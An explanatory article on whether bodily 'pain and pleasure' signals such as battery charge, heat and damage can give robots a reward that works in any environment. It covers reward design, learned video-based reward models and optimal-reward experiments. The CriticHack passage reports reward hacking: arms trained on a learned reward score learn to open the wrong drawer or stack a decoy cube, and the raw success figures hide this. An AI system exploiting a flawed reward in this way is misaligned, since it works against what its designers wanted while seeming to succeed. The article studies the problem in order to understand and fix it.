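# Pain and pleasure signals as a general reward for robots

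## Reward, and where a robot's reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a number it receives after each action. The reward is often zero and sometimes negative. Over many attempts, the program comes to favour actions that lead to more reward, without being told which action was right. Engineers use the method to teach robots to walk, grasp objects and find their way through buildings, but someone must first specify what earns reward in each task. A walking robot might be rewarded for distance covered, and a robot that collects empty cans might get one point per can.

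Rewards like these are specific to one job and often to one place. One proposal is to derive a more general reward from the robot's own body. Damage, overheating and a nearly empty battery would act as pain and lower the reward, while repair, cooling and recharging would act as pleasure and raise it. The robot carries its battery, motors and skin wherever it goes, so the rule that turns their condition into reward should not need rewriting when the robot moves from a kitchen to a warehouse. The proposal's success depends on how far that is true, and on whether a robot that learns to look after its body also learns to do useful work and behave safely.

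"Pain" and "pleasure" here describe what a signal does in learning. Whether a robot with such signals could feel anything is a separate question that cannot be settled by reinforcement learning theory. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the field's standard account never mentions a "feeling" of pleasantness or unpleasantness, and that a framework built on optimisation can do without one. Anyone who wants feeling in the theory has to add it, as Thomas (2025) does explicitly in *Qualia Optimization*, a mathematical exploration of what experience in AI might involve. The paper's first listed assumption is that AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be one.

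### Learning from reward

A household robot that tidies a kitchen might have a battery, motors that heat up as they work, and a touch-sensitive skin that registers bumps and pressure. Its *state* at any moment includes its position, its camera image, its remaining charge, the temperature of its motors, and whatever is pressing on its skin. The robot takes an *action*, such as lifting a cup or turning towards its charging dock, which changes the state, partly in unpredictable ways. A *reward function* turns a state or event into a number, the reward. The robot's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and learning means improving that policy.

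Improving it means getting more reward over the long run, and the usual measure of the long run is a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003 per cent when γ is 0.9. A robot that has to break off tidying and drive to its dock needs a γ close to 1, because it gets no reward until it arrives.

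The *value function*, which is easily confused with the reward function, is the learner's estimate of the future reward from a state. Suppose the reward function takes off one point for every step on which the battery is low and the robot is not charging, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot with a low battery then loses one point per step wherever it is. But its total discounted loss is about 9.6 points if the dock is ten steps away, about 26 if it is thirty steps away, and 100 if there is no dock. The values differ because they depend on the layout of the house. If the robot is moved to another house, the same reward function still applies, but the value function is wrong and the robot has to relearn it.

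How does it learn one? A common method, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s and an action a, and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest result, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest result. In the kitchen, the step onto the dock ends the penalties, so its estimate stays high while the estimates for aimless steps fall. On later trips, the spots beside the dock gain some of that advantage, then the spots beside those. Eventually the hallway leading to the dock has a high value for a robot with a low battery, although the reward function gives no reward for being in a hallway.

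Psychologists call the same effect in animals secondary or conditioned reward. For example, a bell that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding. Primary rewards are those an animal evolved to find rewarding, and a robot's counterpart is the reward given directly by its reward function. Barto explains that in many learning systems a rise in predicted reward acts as a reward, so the robot can learn that it turned the right way before it reaches the dock.

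### The critic outside and the critic inside

This mathematics does not specify where r comes from. The same algorithms can try to maximize reward under any bounded rule that assigns numbers to states. This generality has let the theory spread to very different problems, but the designer of a robot still has to choose the rule, which is the most important decision.

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent that sends out actions and an environment that sends back states. The environment contains a "critic", which scores what happens and sends the agent its reward. Taken literally, the diagram implies that for a robot working in a kitchen, the whole robot is the agent, the kitchen is the environment, and the reward comes from somewhere in the kitchen.

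Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. When an animal finds food, the reward signal comes from its own nervous system, for instance its dopamine system, not from the food. So they redraw the diagram with a larger box, the "organism", which contains the learning agent and an *internal environment*, meaning everything inside the animal except the learner. The critic is now part of this internal environment, which turns sensations from the external environment into states and rewards for the agent. It also turns the agent's decisions into actions on the world, for instance through the muscles.

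The redrawn picture fits the kitchen robot well, as long as the "agent" means something much smaller than the robot. Barto defines the agent as the component that does the reward-based learning and treats everything else in the machine as its environment, including the battery, motors, temperature sensors and skin. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment. The learning program cannot fill the battery at will, for example; it has to get the robot to the dock. The critic is also part of the environment, because a learner that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

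Moving the critic into the robot doesn't change the algorithms, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues acknowledge in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the argument. But it allows the reward to depend on the state of the robot's body. Food rewards a hungry animal more than a full one, so the reward depends on both the food and the animal's hunger. A critic in the robot can likewise reward charging only when the battery is low, or penalize heavy lifting only when the motors are already hot.

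Singh and his co-authors go further and conclude that *all* rewards are internal, so the contrast between internal and external reward is of no use. That seems right for animals but is less convincing for robots, because a robot's designer chooses where to put the critic, and the choice makes a practical difference. An owner can press a button on a phone when the kitchen looks clean, or a camera on the ceiling can count the dirty plates and radio the score to the robot. If that signal counts as internal because the radio receiver is inside the robot, then no reward could ever be external, and the word "internal" would no longer distinguish anything.

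### Internal is not the same as intrinsic

*Internal* and *external* describe where the reward is computed, inside the robot or outside it. *Intrinsic* and *extrinsic* describe what the reward is for. An extrinsic reward is given for a specific outcome, such as a finished task or a recharged battery. An intrinsic reward is given for exploring or learning in itself, for example when the robot encounters something new or surprising. The terms sound alike, and people do confuse them. For example, *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas*, a 2022 paper on simulated agents with emotions, equates external reward with extrinsic motivation and internal reward with intrinsic motivation.

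*How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, uses three children doing homework to distinguish internal from intrinsic motivation. The first child works to avoid punishment by the parents, so the motive is external and extrinsic. The second works in the belief that good results will lead to a dream job. That motive is internal because nobody else supplies it, but it is extrinsic because the homework is still a means to something else. The third child enjoys the problems as much as a video game, so the motive is internal and intrinsic.

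A penalty for a low battery resembles the motive of the child who wants the job. It arises inside the robot, and it pays for an outcome, a charged battery, to which the driving and docking are only means. Some rewards the kitchen robot might have show how the two distinctions cut across each other, and why a designer also has to ask what the critic measures:

| Reward | Place of computation | Purpose | What the critic measures |
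|---|---|---|---|
| Owner presses a button when the kitchen is clean | External | Extrinsic | The owner's opinion of the kitchen |
| On-board camera counts cups in the cupboard | Internal | Extrinsic | The kitchen |
| Points off while the battery is low | Internal | Extrinsic | The body |
| Bonus when the camera shows something the robot failed to predict | Internal | Intrinsic | The robot's own predictions |

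The cup counter is as internal as the battery penalty, but it is useless in a house without cups. Putting the critic on board therefore doesn't make a reward independent of the robot's surroundings. The proposal needs a narrower class, *bodily reward*, which is extrinsic reward computed only from measurements of the robot's own body. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) lists hunger, profit, sales and exam results among the quantities from which future agents might build their own rewards. Of these four, only hunger is bodily; measuring profit, for example, requires a business around the robot.

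Oudeyer and Kaplan also offer a stricter test, taken from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Berlyne counted hunger, thirst and harmful outside agents as sources of extrinsic motivation, and tied intrinsic motivation to properties such as novelty, surprise and incongruity, which depend on comparing one piece of information with another. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore argue that a measure of intrinsic interest must not presuppose what any sensor channel means. If someone swapped the wires of the kitchen robot's sensors before it had learned anything, a reward for surprise would still work, since one stream of numbers can be as surprising as another. The battery penalty works only because a designer knew which wire carried the charge level and that a low reading is bad, so after the swap the robot would be punished for a cool motor or a quiet room.

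Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, reaches the same classification by looking at what the mechanism measures. In animals, extrinsic motivations measure material resources in the body or the surroundings, whereas the typical intrinsic ones measure knowledge and skill in the brain. The two also differ in whether they return. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, while curiosity about an object tends to go away for good once there is nothing left to learn about it. A robot's low battery is like hunger in this respect, because it recurs after charging.

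For robots, however, Baldassarre defines extrinsic motivation by the *user's* goals. A battery penalty then qualifies only indirectly, because the owner of a kitchen robot wants clean plates and cares about charge only because the robot can't work without it. Rewarding the robot for its bodily condition treats it, for the purposes of learning, as an organism in Baldassarre's scheme rather than a tool.

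An earlier version of the same definition tied extrinsic motivation to needs that the body has already detected. *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* (2013) objects that, read strictly, this means an animal would act only once the need had arisen. A robot built that way would start looking for its dock when its battery was already low, which might be too late. A reinforcement learner avoids this problem through its value function. If long tidying sessions far from the dock have ended in penalties before, the states leading up to those penalties acquire a low value, and the robot can learn to recharge while it still has plenty of charge.

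Some researchers class bodily reward as intrinsic. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a 2021 review, puts robots that maintain their internal needs in its section on intrinsic motivation, and reports that this idea has received much attention in social robotics. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) describes intrinsic reward as independent of prior knowledge about the particular task. A battery penalty fits that description, because its designer doesn't need to know what task the robot will do. Barto doubts that there is a clear line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward and prefers a continuum, on which a reward is more extrinsic the more directly it bears on evolutionary success. Eating and charging would both be near the extrinsic end, and play would be far from it.

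A purely bodily reward does not reward curiosity. In the 1940s and 1950s, Clark Hull held that all behaviour stems from bodily drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and that animals are rewarded when a drive falls. Designers of artificial agents adopted the idea, usually by monitoring variables such as power level and temperature and converting a fall in drive into reward. But these drives did not explain some animal behaviour. Barto recounts that, under some conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Robert White, whose 1959 paper did much to change psychologists' minds, concluded that theories like Hull's were incomplete, not that they were wrong. A kitchen robot with a full battery, cool motors and undamaged skin is like a well-fed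 animal, and its bodily reward gives it no reason to leave the dock until one of those conditions changes.

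## Why most rewards depend on their environment

Rewarding a robot for its work can get it to leave the dock, which rewarding only its bodily condition may not do. But rewards for work tend to fail when the robot moves to a new environment. For example, a rule that rewards the robot for each cup its on-board camera counts in the cupboard doesn't work in a house without cups, or in one where a solid door hides them from the camera. If the family is packing to move, the rule still produces a number, but it rewards the opposite of what the family wants, because every cup in the cupboard is one that the robot has failed to pack.

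A task reward is defined by features of the environment its designer had in mind. In another environment, those features may be missing, hidden from the robot's sensors, or related to the goal in a different way. When that happens, someone has to rewrite the reward. How often this is necessary is an empirical question, since some rewards work in many environments. A reward for distance walked, for example, works on most floors but not on a treadmill. Some researchers also dispute that a person has to do the rewriting. One approach has the robot infer what the designer meant, and another has a trained model do the scoring.

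Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, separates two questions that researchers often conflate: how to maximise a given reward efficiently, and where that reward comes from. Most reinforcement learning research addresses the first. Mathewson calls the second the Reward Problem, which includes how to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into a number. Hand-written rewards have worked well so far because the researchers also wrote the environments. But "we do not program the world", and Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work there if every new environment needs its own reward before an agent can start.

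### What the designers had to know

Mathewson's examples are mostly successes. The program that mastered the board game Go received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other move. Even this seemingly general reward depends on knowing who has won, which isn't always obvious in Go, and the various rule sets disagree in rare positions. The designers needed a version of the rules, known as Tromp-Taylor, that gives a computable score for any game, but no comparable rules exist for deciding whether a kitchen is tidy.

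For the team video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers built a reward by adding up many signals from the game, weighted by experts' opinions of their importance and by what worked in trials. They also tried a more general reward based only on winning and losing, but training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway. They had good reason to prefer the first reward, because it used their knowledge of the game to give the program much earlier feedback on how well it was doing. Any broad reward, including a bodily one, may similarly delay feedback and slow training.

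Sony's racing program for Gran Turismo earned reward for progress around the track and lost reward for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. When the opponent ahead was fast enough, the program learned to follow and collect progress points, because overtaking risked a crash. The designers then added a reward for passing. They had to see how the program drove in traffic before they could write that reward, because knowing the track was not enough.

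The oldest example is Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole and scores higher the longer the pole stays up. The designers only had to know how to measure the pole's angle and how far it could lean before it counted as fallen. But the rule still depends on a judgement that upright is good, and a robot that lays planks flat on a floor would need the opposite judgement.

Mathewson also considers moving the reward into the agent, so that people who build environments would not have to design rewards for them. But if each agent computes its own reward, researchers lose the shared standard that lets them compare agents by their scores.

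### Three strengths of "environment-independent"

The claim that a reward needs no rewriting can mean at least three things. A reward is *computable everywhere* if the robot can calculate it in any environment from its own sensors. It is *correctly signed everywhere* if, other things being equal, it rewards only good things and penalises only bad ones in every environment. It is *sufficient everywhere* if a robot that maximises it behaves well in every environment. People who call a reward "general" don't always say which they mean, and the difference matters a great deal for bodily rewards.

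A penalty for a low battery is among the easiest rewards to compute, as long as the sensor works. The charge lies between 0 and 100 per cent in any environment, so the designer can assign a reward to every reading in advance, which no designer can do for everything a camera might see. This difference seems to be the best argument for bodily reward.

The battery penalty's sign is also right nearly everywhere, because a robot without charge can't do anything. Suppose the house floods and the robot has enough charge either to carry someone upstairs or to reach its dock. The penalty still has the right sign, because charge is worth having, but the person is worth far more and the robot has no reward for helping them. The sign is wrong in more unusual cases. A technician measuring how long a full battery lasts needs it to run flat, and when a faulty robot is smashing plates, an empty battery is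 the best outcome available.

The battery penalty fails sufficiency because the same penalty can favour different behaviour in different houses. In an ordinary house, the robot that maximises this reward sits on its dock. In a house where the only socket is behind the fridge, it may unplug the fridge. In a house with no way to charge, a robot with a low battery loses the same amount whatever it does, so the penalty gives it no guidance. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the general point that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, only through the preferences over behaviour that it stands for.

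A collision penalty more often has the wrong sign. The robot's skin can register force anywhere, but pushing through a swing door, digging and breaking up concrete all involve contact that the owner wants. Penalising every hard contact is wrong for those jobs, and penalising only *unwanted* contact requires knowledge of the job, which the robot can't get from its skin. Penalising damage instead of contact helps, because damage is a loss even when it is worth accepting, as when a robot has to tear its skin on broken glass to reach a child. A robot with only a bodily reward would still stay outside, because it would have no reward for reaching the child to outweigh the damage.

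A damage penalty misses some of the worst collisions. A heavy robot can knock over a toddler without damaging itself, and its bodily reward would be the same as if nothing had happened. Bodily reward can be computed in nearly every environment and, if it measures damage, usually has the correct sign, but a designer who relies on it alone will get an idle robot or a dangerous one.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

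*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) accepts that designers write rewards with one environment in mind and changes how the robot interprets them. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The reward favours short routes and discourages driving on grass, but it doesn't cover lava because the designer's map has none. A robot that takes the reward literally and later encounters lava may drive into it.

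Their robot instead asks why the designer chose this reward, and assumes that it was because the reward produced good behaviour on the training map. As a formula:

P(written reward | true reward, training map) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for the possible true rewards. On a map without lava, a true reward with a huge penalty for lava and one with no penalty would lead to the same behaviour. The written reward is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and the robot remains uncertain. It samples some of the possible true rewards, plans for the worst of them, and drives around the lava.

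In simulation, with lava on 5 per cent of the test map, this robot entered lava less often than the one that took its reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava detector and lava appeared only as unfamiliar sensor readings. The method did worse when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot began reasoning about rewards.

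Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this caution, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. A robot whose collision penalty was written for an empty warehouse might refuse to push any door. Their method also assumed that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and it was slow because it had to solve a planning problem explicitly. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the method combines them into a single reward that generalises. Other researchers use computers to search for rewards that work across many environments.

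Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) observe in *GIFT* that rewards learned from demonstrations often fail in new environments because they depend on accidental features of the training data. They use a language model to infer a person's intent by contrasting preferred with rejected behaviour, then match each new situation to a familiar one that is equivalent with respect to that intent. On four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching situations by appearance or word meaning.

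### Reward models that judge from video

The more ambitious alternative replaces the hand-written rule with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Given a video of the robot and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", the model returns a score. A new task then needs a new instruction instead of new code. If this worked in every scene, the main argument for bodily reward would be much weaker.

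Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot, with progress scores from 1 to 5. The best, which they had trained themselves, was off by 0.67 points on average. No model was best throughout, and accuracy varied greatly from scene to scene. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another. They then used two of the models as rewards for a real robot arm, on two tasks in settings that their own model had never seen, and measured success over 20 trials:

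| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

Progress since then has been quick. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It learns partly by predicting which of two videos shows the task done better, so it can use failed attempts that nobody has scored. It was compared with other models on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which had been used to train any of the models. Its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, where 1 is perfect, against 0.50 for the better of the two RoboReward models. When Robometer provided the reward for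 a real robot arm, the arm's success rate rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes. It reached 55 per cent with RoboReward, which often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object.

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain on simulated tasks held out from training. Its learned reward raised success from 55.6 to 58.9 per cent, while the simulator's own reward reached 60.7. Each figure comes from one trained policy, and results varied by two or three points between evaluations, so this gain is weak evidence. Robometer reached 57.4 per cent in the same test, and RoboReward ended below the starting point. Wu and colleagues had stronger results on real robots, where using their model to select which recordings to learn from improved all four tasks by 12 to 80 percentage points.

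Hand-written rules can still transfer well if they measure the right thing. *RoboScape-R* (2025) tested a rule that read the physical state directly from the simulator, and it kept working in a new scene. So did a reward from a *world model*, a network trained on a lot of data to predict how scenes change. A learned reward that had not been trained on the scene gave a meaningless signal. Outside a simulator, a robot can't read the state of a kitchen directly, though it can come close to doing so for its own battery and motors.

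A score that is accurate on average can still be a poor thing to maximise. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the reward was instead the simulator's record of whether the task was done, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical arm, training with Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent.

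Most failed attempts achieve little and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores almost as high as success. Training therefore shifts the arm's behavior away from low-scoring failures and towards anything that scores better, including opening the wrong drawer. Someone who checked only the model's overall accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed this.

In a second task, Luo and colleagues had the arm stack a cube with a decoy cube nearby, in three different arrangements. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in one arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. They had predicted which arrangement would cause the problem from the scores of the untrained policy's attempts. So the same reward was safe or unsafe to maximise depending on where the cubes stood. Rescoring each attempt on images that showed the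 irrelevant objects in their original places removed the problem, which suggests that such errors can be fixed once someone knows what to look for.

Given a camera and an instruction, learned models can now compute rewards in a wide range of scenes. Unlike a bodily reward, they can reward work that someone wants. But they aren't yet sufficient either, and their errors are harder to predict than a charge sensor's.

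### What a reward cannot express

Some limits would remain even with better sensors and models. Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, the standard kind, which depend on the current state, action or transition but not on earlier history. It proves that in some environments, no Markov reward can express certain tasks.

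A robot cleans the kitchen and then the hall, and can either mop or vacuum in each. The owner wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, and doesn't mind which. For both acceptable plans to earn the maximum reward, mopping and vacuuming must be equally good in each room. But then mopping both rooms also earns the maximum, and no choice of rewards can prevent it. Enlarging the state solves this, for instance by having the robot remember which tool it used in the kitchen. The robot's body already holds some of this history, since a hot motor indicates recent effort. Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in tiny environments and, under nearly every condition, found some that no reward could express, so the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

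*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward always exists when the goal is one fixed policy, such as 1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But writing that reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little need for the robot to learn. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that real robots rarely find the best policy, so a useful reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

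Another theorem by Abel and colleagues matters more for a robot that moves between environments. It shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Suppose the reward depends only on which room the robot is in, and the task is "turn left at the end of the hall". If left leads to the kitchen and right to the bathroom, the kitchen must have the higher reward. In the mirror-image house, the bathroom must have the higher reward. A designer who doesn't know which house the robot will enter therefore can't write a room-based reward for this task.

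In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) avoid this result by defining a goal as a ranking of possible histories of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories, with no reference to the environment. They proved that a Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if the ranking satisfies five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice. The fifth is that adding the same experience before two possible futures changes the strength of the preference between them only by a discount factor. One reward function then expresses the goal in every environment with the same kinds of observation and action.

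The two results are compatible because "turn left" prescribes behaviour, while "stay charged and undamaged" ranks outcomes. An environment-independent reward is at least possible for bodily goals like the second. Bowling and colleagues require that the designer can rank every possible history, including those from places nobody has imagined. This requirement is hard to meet for camera images but more reasonable for charge, temperature and damage.

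A single reward number can't express some sensible instructions about the body, such as "Deliver as many parcels as you can, but keep expected damage below this limit." Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, which rules out such limits except in degenerate cases. With a weighted sum, enough parcels will justify any amount of damage. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related philosophical point that a single number can't represent values that are incomparable or have no common scale.

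Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what a robot *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started. These typically can't be written as a Markov reward either. For example, a household robot might be told never to go so far that it couldn't get back to its dock. A penalty for a low battery only approximates this instruction, because a robot stranded behind a locked door with plenty of charge would receive no penalty.

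## Which rewards work across many environments

A reward can express the right goal in every environment and still be hard to learn from. Suppose a designer will judge a kitchen robot by how many dishes it puts away in its first year, in a house the designer has never seen. One point per dish expresses that goal exactly. But the robot may drain its battery many times before it learns that charging lets it put away more dishes, and it might put away more if it also lost points for a low battery. Singh and colleagues proposed testing many reward functions in many environments and keeping the one that gives the best results.

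### What makes a reward optimal

Their definition starts from a particular learner, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a *fitness function*, which scores the learner's whole life. In the kitchen, fitness could be the number of dishes put away in the year. To test a candidate reward r, the designer draws an environment at random, lets the learner live there and learn from r, and scores the resulting history h with the fitness function F. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest average score:

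r* = arg max E[F(h)]

The average E is taken over the range of environments and over the luck within each life. The learner itself only ever receives r.

The candidates include the *fitness-based* reward, which gives points for exactly what fitness measures, here one point per dish. The optimal reward is the best of the candidates, so on average it does at least as well as the fitness-based one. Only experiments can show whether it does much better.

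The definition involves two nested searches. The designer (or evolution) looks for a reward that suits the range of environments, and during each life the learner looks for a value function that suits one of them. Singh and colleagues therefore expected the reward to reflect what all the environments have in common, and the value function to reflect what is specific to one. The kitchen robot's reward should include a penalty for a low battery, while the robot learns the way to the dock through its value function. A bonus for standing in the hallway might speed up learning in a house where the hallway leads to the dock, but it would distract the robot in most others.

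Bodily signals have an advantage in this kind of search because the robot has the same body in every house. Similarly, Singh and colleagues argue in their later paper that an animal's internal environment varies relatively little between individuals or generations, so evolution can base rewards on it.

### A penalty for thirst

The first experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* used a simulated agent on a 6-by-6 grid with walls it had to walk around. Food was in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and both stayed there for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step. After drinking, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty.

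The agent learned by Q-learning and knew its position, but the reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. A reward function was therefore just four numbers, each between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 combinations, and this one gave the highest fitness:

| Agent's condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
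| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most because the agent was hungry most of the time. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. In the other two rows, a thirsty agent gets more for eating than one that isn't thirsty, which looks strange. Singh and colleagues ignored those rows when they analysed thirst because the agent was so rarely free of hunger.

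Penalising thirst speeds up learning, even though water brings no fitness. A learner with unlimited time would not need the penalty, because the value of food would eventually spread back to the water through the value function. But if the walk from water to food takes ten steps, the agent has only about a 35 per cent chance of arriving before it is thirsty again, so most early trips end with nothing to eat and little sign that drinking was useful. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately, though the agent still has to find the water. After learning, it walked back and forth between the two corners.

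Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only penalties within a narrow range beat it, and performance peaked at 0.04. With some of the other rewards, agents spent far more time not thirsty but ate too little. An agent that gets the maximum reward of 1 for not being thirsty has no reason to leave the water. Even a more moderate penalty can make the walk to the food look too risky, because the agent may get thirsty again on the way.

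Thirst in this experiment is much like a low battery, since both matter only because they prevent something else. The result suggests that a designer should add a penalty for low charge to the robot's reward for doing dishes, but that too large a penalty would keep the robot near its dock.

The same experiment also shows that small details of a reward can matter a lot. The simplest fitness-based reward, which was positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. Allowing a small negative reward for hunger helped a lot, probably because it led the agent to try new actions. The agent's estimates of how good each action was all started near zero, so any action that led to a penalty soon looked worse than those it had not tried.

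Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming on the same grid to evolve small computer programs that served as reward functions. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best one outperformed the best of the 3,240, since it wasn't limited to a fixed list of values. Letting the programs also use the agent's position improved the result slightly. This is mild evidence against basing rewards on the body alone. Food and water were always in corners, so position may have been somewhat useful in every environment. Adding two or four random numbers to the inputs barely slowed the search, which is encouraging for robots with many irrelevant sensors.

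### Boxes and worms

The second experiment kept the grid but put a box in each of two random corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat on that step because the food escaped once the box was fully open. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing on each step. The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes, and Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidate rewards.

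In one version of the experiment, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no agent could gain fitness in that time. The best reward still encouraged opening boxes, because a hungry agent lost 0.01 on each step when a box was half-open and 0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

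The best reward also led agents to run between the two boxes and eat from both. This was efficient because the trip usually took less time than an open box took to close. With the best fitness-based reward, agents mostly waited beside one box. Agents trained with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

A reward for opening boxes isn't bodily, because the agent has to recognise a box. It is useful only because every environment in the range had boxes with food in them. So the search favours rewards based on whatever the environments share, which isn't always something bodily.

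Singh and colleagues later added an experiment in which the useful signal came from inside the agent, though not from its body's condition. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could only see when standing on it. Whenever it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place. The average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps was:

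| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best mixture of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The bird planned with a model that couldn't represent where it had already looked. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. The best mix of rewards for novelty and eating weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily. A robot rewarded only for satisfying its hunger would have starved in this world, even though that was the right goal.

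### The best reward depends on the learner

The bird needed a bonus for novelty because its planning was flawed. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Singh and Lewis, Sorg (2011) separates the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's reward, which the agent learns from. Sorg's central claim is that giving the agent a different reward from the designer's helps when the agent is limited in its ability to learn or plan.

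In one of Sorg's experiments, the best reward to give an agent could differ sharply from the designer's own values. The agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond without eating it and catch a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and penalised fish, because the agent would not have had enough time left to benefit from learning to fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms, although the grid, the food and the designer's wishes were the same. The switch required an even longer lifetime for agents that took more random actions, since they found it harder to carry a worm all the way to the pond.

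In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A novelty bonus helped when that limit was a few steps. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach any worm, no other reward did better than the designer's own.

If bodily reward is mainly an aid to learning, it should matter less as robots get better at learning and planning. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. Caring about food and sex is useful because real creatures lack that understanding. By the same reasoning, a robot that could foresee every consequence would need no reward for charging. If it earned one point per dish, it would go to the dock so that it could keep earning points.

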